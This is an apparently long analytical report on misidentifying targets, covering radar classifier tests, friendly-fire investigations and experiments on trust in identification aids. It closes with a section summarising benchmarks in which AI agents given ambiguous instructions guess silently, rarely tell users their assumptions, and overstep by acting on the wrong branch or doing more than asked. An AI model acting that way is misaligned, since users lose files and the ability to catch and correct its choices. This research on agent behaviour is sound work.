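A test score measures performance on the test's images, which often differ from what a system will encounter in use. Some radar tests use small images that developers have cropped around a single object. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 74 papers on classifying ships in such images. If every image contains a ship, the score cannot measure how often the software would mistake a rock or a wave for one.

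Classifiers can also score well for the wrong reason. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared classifiers on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles, and they found that some classifiers trained on it relied partly on the background. If the training and test images of a tank all come from the same field, a classifier can score well by recognising the texture of the ground. It may then fail when the tank is somewhere else. One way to detect this problem is to cover the vehicle in each test image and check whether the classifier still names the right class more often than it would by chance.

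Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, measured how errors grow as sensor data gets worse. Their system sorts aircraft and missiles into eight types using movement, altitude and the strength of the radar echo. No suitable public data existed, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each type. They trained the system on 70% of the flights and tested it on 20%, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test data:

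| Noise level | Accuracy with noise added to each measurement | Accuracy with noise proportional to each measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| 0.7 | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Bhutia and colleagues consider the lower noise levels realistic, and at those levels the system loses only a few percentage points. So it can handle imprecise measurements of the aircraft it was trained on, but this result doesn't show what would happen if real aircraft flew differently from the simulated ones.

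In the simulation, airliners fly at between 75 and 105 metres per second, or roughly 150 to 200 knots. Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing at about 360 knots when the captain of the Vincennes asked about it. An aircraft at that speed and height falls outside the simulation's limits for an airliner but inside its limits for a helicopter or a fighter. The 88% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the system would classify a real airliner on a normal flight.

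Accuracy figures for systems in military use are scarce. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon platform discussed in the previous section, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Developers keep changing the software, so these figures may be out of date. They also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so they don't show what share of Maven's alarms were right. More recent public figures, such as the capacity of 5,000 targets a day, describe Maven's speed rather than its accuracy.

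### Answering "bomber or airliner"

The system that Bhutia and colleagues designed can also give two aircraft types as its answer, for example "bomber or airliner", and narrow the answer to one type as more evidence comes in. It can do this for bombers and airliners, and for military and civilian helicopters. In the simulation, the two types in each pair have almost the same speeds, turn rates and radar echoes, so classifiers often confuse them.

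The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence in which one can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The system splits each flight into one-second windows. Three classifiers examine each window and give a probability for each of the eight types. For each classifier, the system then does the following:

1. It multiplies the probabilities by the classifier's accuracy. The remainder, equal to the error rate, becomes belief in "any of the eight types".
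2. It compares the resulting beliefs in bomber, *b*, and airliner, *a*, by calculating α = |b − a| / (b + a). This is close to 0 when the two are nearly equal and close to 1 when one dominates.
3. It leaves a share α of the belief with the two separate types and moves the rest to "bomber or airliner".

Take a classifier with an accuracy of 80% and two invented sets of probabilities:

| | Close call | Clear case |
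|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities for bomber / airliner / all others | 50% / 40% / 10% | 85% / 5% / 10% |
| Belief in "bomber" | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Belief in "airliner" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Belief in "bomber or airliner" | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Belief in the other six types | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Belief in "any of the eight types" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An ordinary classifier would answer "bomber" in both cases, but this method answers "bomber or airliner" in the close one. Under the formulas, "bomber" alone scores higher than the pair only when the classifier rates it more than about 3.6 times as likely as "airliner".

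The system then multiplies the beliefs from the three classifiers, and does the same from one second to the next. Each product goes to whatever the two answers have in common. If the belief in "bomber or airliner" is 0.64 in the first second and the belief in "bomber" is 0.60 in the next, the product, 0.384, goes to "bomber", the only type in both answers, so later evidence narrows the pair. If one classifier supports "bomber" and another supports "airliner", the answers have nothing in common. The standard rule discards that product and scales up the rest, which can produce unwarranted certainty. Bhutia and colleagues instead add the product to "bomber or airliner", so that disagreement counts as uncertainty between the two types.

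The new system classified 88% of the windows correctly, compared with 81% for the best single classifier and 85% for the standard rule for combining all three classifiers over time. It misclassified 251 bomber windows, down from 475 with the standard rule.

However, Bhutia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it *contained* the true type. For a bomber, "bomber or airliner" scored as well as "bomber", so a system that never told the two apart could get full marks on both. Some of the improvement may therefore come from vaguer answers. To check this, one would want to know how often the system named a pair, how long it took to settle on one type, and how often its single answers were right.

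A vaguer answer can be more useful than a wrong one. On the Vincennes, the large screen in front of the captain showed "F-14" but not an officer's warning that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. A label that showed both possibilities might have prompted someone to look for evidence to distinguish them, such as whether the aircraft was climbing.

In a second stage, the same system uses the open answer to predict whether an aircraft is hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. It assigns each type a threat level, and puts "bomber or airliner" in the middle level with military helicopters, along with "any of the eight types". The system classifies an aircraft as attacking if it is pointing towards one's own aircraft and getting closer, which an airliner on a converging route may do. Under the published rules, an attacking object in the middle level can count as hostile, whereas one recognised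 as an airliner would count only as suspicious. An airliner can therefore be classified as hostile because the first stage could not distinguish it from a bomber.

The open answers also cover only the types on the list. Even "any of the eight types" excludes a weather balloon or a cruise missile. A classifier that encounters one of these needs a way to answer "something else", as it does with the combine harvester.

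## Expectation, confirmation and trust in identification aids

When a classifier outputs "bomber or airliner", or an IFF challenge gets no reply, a person still has to decide what the object is. People often rely on what they already expect, and colleagues who share the expectation may then confirm it. Investigators have traced this process in several American attacks on friendly forces. Researchers have also tested how readily people follow an identification aid that can be wrong, and their results only partly match the incidents.

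### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15 pilots had orders to search the no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft before other coalition aircraft came in, so they expected no friendly traffic ahead of them. The Black Hawks had entered earlier, and the crew of the E-3 radar aircraft controlling the airspace had spoken to them by radio.

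The Air Force's accident investigation reconstructed what happened next:

1. At 10:22 the lead pilot reported a low, slow contact about 40 nautical miles away. A controller on the E-3 replied that the radar showed nothing there.
2. The lead pilot sent IFF challenges in two modes. Coalition aircraft were supposed to use one Mode 1 code outside the zone and another inside it, and the helicopters were still using the outside code, so that challenge failed. In Mode 4, the encrypted form, the pilot briefly saw a friendly reply and then nothing. The investigators could not establish why.
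3. At 10:25 the lead pilot reported the contact again. This time a controller answered that there were radar returns at that spot, but did not say whose they were.
4. The lead pilot flew past for a look, hesitated between two Soviet-built types, and settled on the Hind, an attack helicopter that Iraq flew. The wingman made a separate pass and radioed "Tally two", which means "I can see two aircraft".
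5. The lead pilot took this as agreement and told the E-3 that the fighters were engaging. The controller acknowledged the message. At about 10:30 each F-15 destroyed one helicopter.

The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified the helicopters. His reply to the lead pilot was true, but it would have been true of any two helicopters. He outranked the lead pilot, so deference to a superior does not explain why he did not challenge the identification.

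The Black Hawks looked somewhat like Hinds because they carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings. The pilots also had little training in recognising helicopters and saw these only for seconds, at high speed. But the lead pilot hesitated between two types of enemy helicopter. He does not seem to have considered a friendly one, and a closer look helps only if the right answer is among those being compared.

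GAO reviewed the Air Force's investigation in 1997 and pointed out that the investigators' report had not discussed the pilots' duty to consult the senior officer aboard the E-3 about unknown aircraft. Task force officials told GAO they had seen no need to hurry. The helicopters were slow and threatened nobody, so the pilots could have spent several more minutes identifying them.

### Checks that would have passed anyway

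The pilots therefore had four apparent confirmations: no lasting IFF reply, no objection from the E-3, a visual identification and the wingman's answer. How much each one was worth depends on a ratio:

P(check passes | identification is right) / P(check passes | identification is wrong)

Suppose the lead pilot was 90% sure the helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman would say "Tally two" 95% of the time if they were and 90% of the time if they were not (all these figures are invented). The reply is then only about 1.06 times as likely if they were Hinds, so it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and the lead pilot should now be 90.5% sure. If the wingman had named the type independently, and would have wrongly agreed only 10% of the time, agreement would be 9.5 times as likely if they were Hinds and would justify nearly 99% confidence.

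The Mode 1 challenge was even less informative. Neither an Iraqi helicopter nor a Black Hawk with the wrong code would have answered it, so the ratio was 1. The brief Mode 4 reply was the only result that suggested a friendly aircraft, and the lead pilot discounted it when it did not last.

The controllers' silence is harder to judge. A pilot could reasonably assume that they would speak up if they knew of friendly helicopters in the area. But the E-3's crew were unclear about who was responsible for the helicopters, and each controller could assume a colleague was looking after them, so the controllers were likely to stay silent whether or not the helicopters were friendly.

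### Orange panels on British vehicles

Checks can also fail after someone has noticed the right clue. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a column of British reconnaissance vehicles north of Basra, killing Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull and wounding other soldiers. The vehicles carried bright orange panels, which coalition forces used to identify friendly vehicles to pilots.

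The British board of inquiry found that the pilots had seen the panels and mistaken them for rockets. In a cockpit recording that a British newspaper published in 2007, one pilot asked a controller on the ground whether there were any friendly forces so far north, and the controller answered that the pilots were well clear of friendlies. When the pilots later noticed something orange on the vehicles, they first thought it might be panels. But they remembered the controller's answer, and one of them suggested that the vehicles were carrying orange rockets.

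Orange panels are a deliberate signal, and orange rockets would be unusual for an army to carry. Judging by colour alone, "friend" was by far the better explanation. The pilots rejected it because they thought the controller had already ruled it out. The formula from the first section gives the same result. If P(o), the expectation of a friend, is zero, multiplying it by even the strongest evidence still gives zero.

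The controller had been discussing other targets and had not seen this column. As at Kunduz, an answer meant for one place was applied to another. A more useful question would have given the column's position and mentioned the orange objects, so that the controller had something to compare with the known positions of British troops. The pilots learned only after attacking that there were friendly vehicles in the area.

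### The night the USS Gettysburg fired on its own aircraft

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea on 21 December 2024. The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable.

The cruiser had been in the area for three days. Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. For weeks, the strike group's IFF equipment had been failing repeatedly, and Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to share their tracks, had been getting worse. During the deployment, the cruiser had also spent nearly 60% of its time at sea away from the carrier whose jets it was protecting.

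| Time on 21 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the mission | Staff plan the air defence in a briefing that the responsible commander has not fully approved and that does not reach every unit. |
| About 17:00 | The carrier's jets take off for planned strikes. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond faster than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain is surprised and calls superiors to object. |
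| As the jets return | Some radio messages go unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser believe that all friendly aircraft have landed. The crew labels two returning Super Hornets "unknown". |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly markings on a track that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us." |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The cruiser fires at both jets. The first missile destroys one after its two crew members eject. The second passes one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and explodes in the water. |
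| Until about 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working. How strongly a missing reply suggests a missile depends on how reliably friendly replies get through. In an invented example where 99 in 100 friendly replies reach the ship, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If half the replies are lost, it is only twice as likely. The crew, believing the systems worked, could have read its screens correctly and still given the silence far too much weight.

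The belief that everyone had landed also contributed to the misidentification, much like the A-10 pilots' belief that there were no friendly forces so far north. It implied that an approaching object could hardly be a friendly jet. Counting the aircraft aboard the carrier could have tested that belief without relying on either of the faulty systems.

Expectation briefly misled the first jet's crew too. They watched the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone they had also been looking for. They realized their mistake only when the missile turned towards them.

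The Navy removed the cruiser's captain in January 2025. It blacked out many of the report's conclusions, including those on accountability, so outsiders can follow the sequence of errors better than they can judge who was responsible for each.

### Losses in 2026

Much less is known about the American jets that friendly forces have brought down since. Kuwaiti forces shot down three F-15Es in March 2026, and an Iranian missile downed one of the pilots again about a month later, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. Public reports do not make clear why the Kuwaitis took the jets for enemies. On 4 December 2026 an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later the US military gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that pointed to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang,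 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, adds that the pilot ejected and was in good condition, and that Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships and American forces in the area beforehand. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation has only begun. Neither incident can yet serve as evidence about expectation or identification aids.

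### Testing expectation in a simulated village

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show how often an expectation leads to the wrong shot, because researchers can give people different expectations and show them the same targets.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a Canadian military research project in which 28 reservists each patrolled a simulated village. Each reservist met 48 figures, one at a time, and had to decide whether each was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some blocks of encounters, the researchers included a warning of a general threat in the instructions. They also varied how many signs of hostility an enemy showed and how obvious these were.

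Reservists who expected a threat reported more enemies. They were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, though this increase was only marginally significant. Stronger signs improved accuracy. The experiment weakly supports the investigators' explanation, and a written warning on a computer screen is a mild substitute for weeks of missile attacks. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) argued that, for this reason, soldiers need practice in countering false expectations under stress as well as training in recognition skills. The paper proposed research and had no results showing that such training works.

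### An aid that can only recognise friends

Some armies have tried rifle-mounted versions of IFF. The soldier aims a laser at someone, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. As with aircraft, the lack of an answer does not prove the target is an enemy. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) is a study of how people use this kind of aid, and was part of the same Canadian project.

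They first needed a way to measure reliance. Counting mistakes is not enough, because someone may shoot at more friends either from being worse at telling them apart or from being readier to shoot at everyone. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H* (the share of enemies that a person shoots at) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of friends that a person shoots at):

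- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A person who shoots at 90% of enemies and 10% of friends has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Another who shoots at 97% of enemies and 25% of friends has almost the same d′, but a c of −0.60. The second person tells friend from enemy about as well as the first but is more willing to fire.

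Each aid also has a best level of bias. Suppose that 80% of the targets that give no answer are enemies, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A shooter should fire unless the target's appearance favours "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If only 60% are enemies, the shooter should hold fire when appearance favours "friend" by more than 1.5 to 1. Someone who keeps shooting as if the figure were 80% is relying too much on the lack of an answer. Wang and colleagues compared each participant's actual bias with the best one for the aid in use.

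Participants who learned the aid's true reliability relied on it appropriately. Without that information, participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief was not closely related to reliance. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how many mistaken shots knowing the aid's reliability would prevent.

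In a later experiment in the project, the researchers compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as the reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately.

### A warning that did not help

Telling people about a fault had no effect in another Canadian experiment. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) gave volunteers a simulated handheld map with blue dots for friendly soldiers. The volunteers guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot only the enemies among the figures crossing in front of them. In a first experiment, 24 people had shot at fewer friends with the map than without an aid, and a rifle-mounted identify-friend-foe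 (IFF) device had helped about as much.

The second experiment, also with 24 people, added a 10-second delay to the dots. Everyone did one block with a live map, one with the delay and no warning, one with the delay and a warning, and a last one with the live map again. The researchers discarded one person's data for poor performance.

Participants shot at more than 90% of the enemies in every block. They shot at friends far more often in the two delayed blocks than in the live ones, and the warning made no detectable difference (p = 0.82, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as a real difference). Every participant did the warned delayed block after the unwarned one, so they also had more practice with the delayed map by then.

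The two Canadian results may differ because of what users could do with the information. Knowing that 80% of silent targets are enemies helps someone decide how readily to shoot, but knowing that a dot is 10 seconds old doesn't tell them where the friendly soldier is now. Users should have trusted an empty patch of map much less. However, the instructions also stressed that every enemy who got past might attack an orphanage. Bryant and Smith had added this warning because participants in earlier trials were too reluctant to shoot.

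### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a much larger experiment to test whether people change their minds when an aid disagrees with them. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants learned to use a few features to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's, and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. A random draw determined whether the recommendation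 was right.

People switched their answers 23% of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised that rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Knowledge of AI and experience with it had a larger effect. The predicted rate of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject.

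Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have cast doubt on it. Switching is an imperfect measure of this bias because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the proportion of switches that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This rise is better evidence that knowledge helps than the switching rate alone.

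In the test of reliability information, the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one, because chance determined whether each was right. The description therefore made people slightly more willing to accept bad advice as well as good. The test measures how much people respond to a claim about reliability, whereas Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the claim is true.

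### Cadets and the public

Most of those participants would never have to identify aircraft as part of their job. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by looking:

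| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with the other kind of advice. The last row is the more useful measure of automation bias. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

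Kahn and colleagues treat the second percentage as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The numbers don't seem to support this. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. This is almost exactly the number analysed, so the analysis apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to switch, but would still have counted as rejecting the advice.

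The difference in automation bias looks sturdier, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets averaged 77% in practice and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking the AI's answer. The difference in bias remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more interested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it.

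Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but the crew of the Gettysburg wrongly believed that its equipment was working.

### Where the experiments and incidents disagree

In these surveys, most people kept their first answer, but in the Patriot shootdowns, crews trained to trust the system acted on its false classifications. One likely reason is that survey participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they heard any advice. The Patriot crews saw the machine's label first and never saw the aircraft, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

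The advice in the surveys was also wrong about half the time, which people may notice, whereas real aids are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for soldiers, the surveys may understate how readily crews accept an aid's rare mistakes.

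People can also follow worthless advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which a robot gave participants random advice and their accuracy fell by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This suggests that bad advice is more likely to make people spare an enemy than attack a friend. The incident records are unlikely to show this pattern, because boards of inquiry rarely investigate cases in which an enemy was spared.

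The largest gap concerns errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of following wrong advice, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. But missing information was central to both the Black Hawk and Gettysburg cases. The F-15 pilots received no lasting IFF reply and no objection from the E-3 crew, and the Gettysburg's crew trusted systems that could no longer reliably identify friendly aircraft.

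Users therefore benefit from being told how reliable an aid is, if the figure is accurate and they can act on it. The experiments with a fading graphic suggest showing users the figure when they are making the decision. An average from months of testing would have been of little use to the crew of the Gettysburg, who needed to know whether the IFF and the data link were working that night.

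## How AI agents handle ambiguous instructions

At Kunduz, the gunship crew had a description that fitted two buildings, and it asked the ground controller for confirmation several times before firing. An AI agent whose instruction fits two files can usually ask its user too. If it instead chooses one and carries on without telling the user, it has made a silent commitment, and the user may not find out until the wrong file is gone. Researchers have measured how often agents ask and how often they guess, mostly with agents that analyse data, write software or manage servers.

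### How researchers build the tests

Most of these tests start from a clear task with a known answer. The researchers then:

1. remove or blur one detail that the agent needs, such as the name of the column to predict;
2. check that the new version has at least two plausible readings, and that choosing between them changes the result;
3. run the same agent on both versions and score it against the original answer each time.

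Since the rest of the task stays the same, the drop in score measures what the missing detail was worth.

The middle check is the hard part. An agent can recover a missing detail without asking if another file contains it, and if one reading is much more natural than the other, choosing it is reasonable. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, handles this by removing so much of a problem's logic that nobody could write the code correctly without asking "What should I do with this data?" However, its prompt also tells agents to ask when something is unclear, so the test measures how well they ask but gives little evidence of whether they would ask without being told to.

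The "intended" answer is only the reading that the researchers chose to score as correct. An agent given a truly ambiguous instruction cannot know which reading that is, so choosing the other one is bad luck. The agent can still notice that there are two readings, and then either ask the user which one they meant or say which one it chose.

### Two columns that could both be the target

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on 112 tasks in the style of Kaggle contests, where competitors train a model on past data to predict new values. They hid what the agent should predict in 51 of the tasks, and how its predictions would be scored in the other 61.

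The original goal of one of the 51 tasks was to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour, which was in a column called "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1", replaced most of the other column names with codes and added an invented column called "val_2". They then told the agent to "predict value".

To make the invented column as believable as the real one, the researchers first scored each row using columns that had little to do with the true target. They then sorted the rows by score and assigned them the true target's values in ascending order. The new column therefore held the same values as the real one, but in a different order that still depended on the rest of the data. They also added noise until a standard model could predict both columns about equally well, although a sizeable gap remained in seven tasks. Six methods of guessing which column was real, three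 of them using language models, were right in 49% to 63% of the 51 tasks. With so few tasks, none of these results is clearly better than chance.

Stoisser and colleagues ran five models in OpenCode, a program that lets a model write and run code. Scores go from 0 to 1. In the "could ask" condition, the agent could ask one short question, and a language model playing the user answered it truthfully.

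| Model | Score, clear task | Score, ambiguous task | Score, could ask | Wrong target, ambiguous task | Wrong target, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

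Someone tossing a coin would choose the wrong column half the time, so error rates of 39% to 63% are no surprise. They also account for nearly all of the lost score. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.85 in the 27% of runs where it predicted the right column and 0.14 in the 63% where it did not. The remaining runs produced nothing usable and scored zero, which gives

0.27 × 0.85 + 0.63 × 0.14 ≈ 0.32

The agent could still build good models, but it often built them for the wrong column.

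In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash used the sum of the two candidate columns as its target instead of choosing one of them. It inferred that the columns were rentals by casual and by registered riders, which were separate columns in the original data, and added them to get the total. But "val_1" was already the total.

### A missing measure of success

In the other 61 tasks, the agent knew what to predict but not how its predictions would be scored. One task was to find the aerial photographs that contain a cactus. The original instructions said that the score would depend on how well the agent ranked photographs with a cactus above those without one, so it should submit probabilities. The ambiguous version mentioned only "a standard evaluation procedure". An agent that expected to be scored on the number of right answers might submit a yes or no for each photograph, which would lose most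 of the ranking.

The losses were smaller here, 0.04 to 0.09, though scores on the clear tasks were also low, 0.11 to 0.31. When the agents could ask a question, all five scored within 0.01 of their results on the clear tasks.

Stoisser and colleagues count 16% to 62% of the ambiguous runs as silent failures, depending on the model, but this range combines two kinds of result. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent built a serious model for the wrong measure. In 8% to 49%, it hardly built a model at all and submitted something like a copied example file or the same value in every row. The researchers treat these empty submissions as another response to ambiguity. That fits Claude Haiku 4.5, whose share of empty submissions fell from 21% to 5% when it could ask questions. But the share barely changed for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 49% to 46%, and stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two models probably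 had some other difficulty with the tasks, so GPT-5.4 Nano's 62% silent failure rate overstates the effect of ambiguity.

### Noticing the gap and telling the user

In the ambiguous condition the agents had nobody to ask. But any of them could have ended with a line such as "I assumed you meant val_1; tell me if you wanted val_2." To find out whether they did, the researchers had a language model examine each run's trace (the record of the agent's reasoning and code) and its final answer separately. These are the results for the tasks with two candidate columns:

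| Model | Trace names the gap | Trace hints at it | No sign in trace | Answer invites correction | Answer only states the choice | Answer mentions no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% | 0% | 56% | 44% |
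| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% | 4% | 65% | 30% |

Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the gap in 64% of its traces. Three quarters of its final answers stated the choice it had made, but none presented that choice as an assumption the user could overrule. Stoisser and colleagues count even the answers that stated the choice as silent commitment. That is a little strict, because a user who knows what "val_1" contains could read "I predicted val_1" and catch the mistake. But the sentence doesn't mention that there was another candidate, so a user who doesn't already suspect a problem has little reason to check.

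Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever named the gap, even in its trace. A rule to report all assumptions might change little for this model, because it may not have recognised that it was making one. But such a rule could work well for Gemini 3 Flash, since the warning is often already in a record that the user may never open, much like the analyst's note about Minab.

When the missing detail was the measure of success, the agent gave no sign of noticing in 91% to 100% of each model's traces. This may be because an agent must choose a column before it can start training a model, but it can finish the job without ever thinking about the measure.

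### Needed and needless questions

An agent can always get the missing detail by asking about everything, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. Stoisser and colleagues also let agents ask a question on clear tasks, which required none, and compared two prompts. The permissive prompt told the agent it could ask one question. The strict prompt told it to ask only if it could not solve the task from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for needless questions. Each cell below shows how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, followed by how often it asked on clear ones.

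| Model | Target hidden, permissive | Target hidden, strict | Measure hidden, permissive | Measure hidden, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
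| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

With the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question every time, so its asking did not indicate whether a task was ambiguous. In the first group, 88% of its needless questions about clear tasks were about style. In the second group, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's needless questions went beyond what the simulated user was allowed to answer.

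The researchers conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask, which is true of most of the models, though Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to doing so. With the strict prompt, it asked for 94% of the missing targets and 70% of the missing measures, and it never asked when the task was clear. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 asked for only a third of the missing targets and none of the missing measures. Not asking for the measures may have been sensible, because the prompt included the threat of a penalty and the missing measure lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.04.

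*Ambig-SWE* (2025) found much the same with earlier models on real software bugs. It used vaguer versions of tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test in which agents repair existing programs. The models had trouble telling vague reports from complete ones. When they interacted with a simulated user about the vague ones, their performance rose by as much as 74% compared with no interaction.

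### Acting on the wrong branch or server

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied commands that are harder to undo than modeling the wrong column, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or rolling back a release. They wrote 69 kinds of task, each in 32 versions that differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in isolated test environments with nobody approving their commands, and a program compared each environment before and after the agent's work.

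Vague references to the object caused the most trouble. When the instruction named the object exactly, the agent touched a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this rose to 75.1%, and the share in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. The agents were only slightly more cautious with these references, acting in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. If four branches fit "the old one" equally well, a random choice is wrong 75% of the time. So the agents' mistake was to choose when the reference was ambiguous, and they need not have been bad at choosing between candidates.

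Ji and colleagues tested three models, running two of them in more than one harness (the program that passes a model's commands to the computer). An agent "overstepped" if it touched a wrong object or did more than the task required.

| Harness and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
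| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
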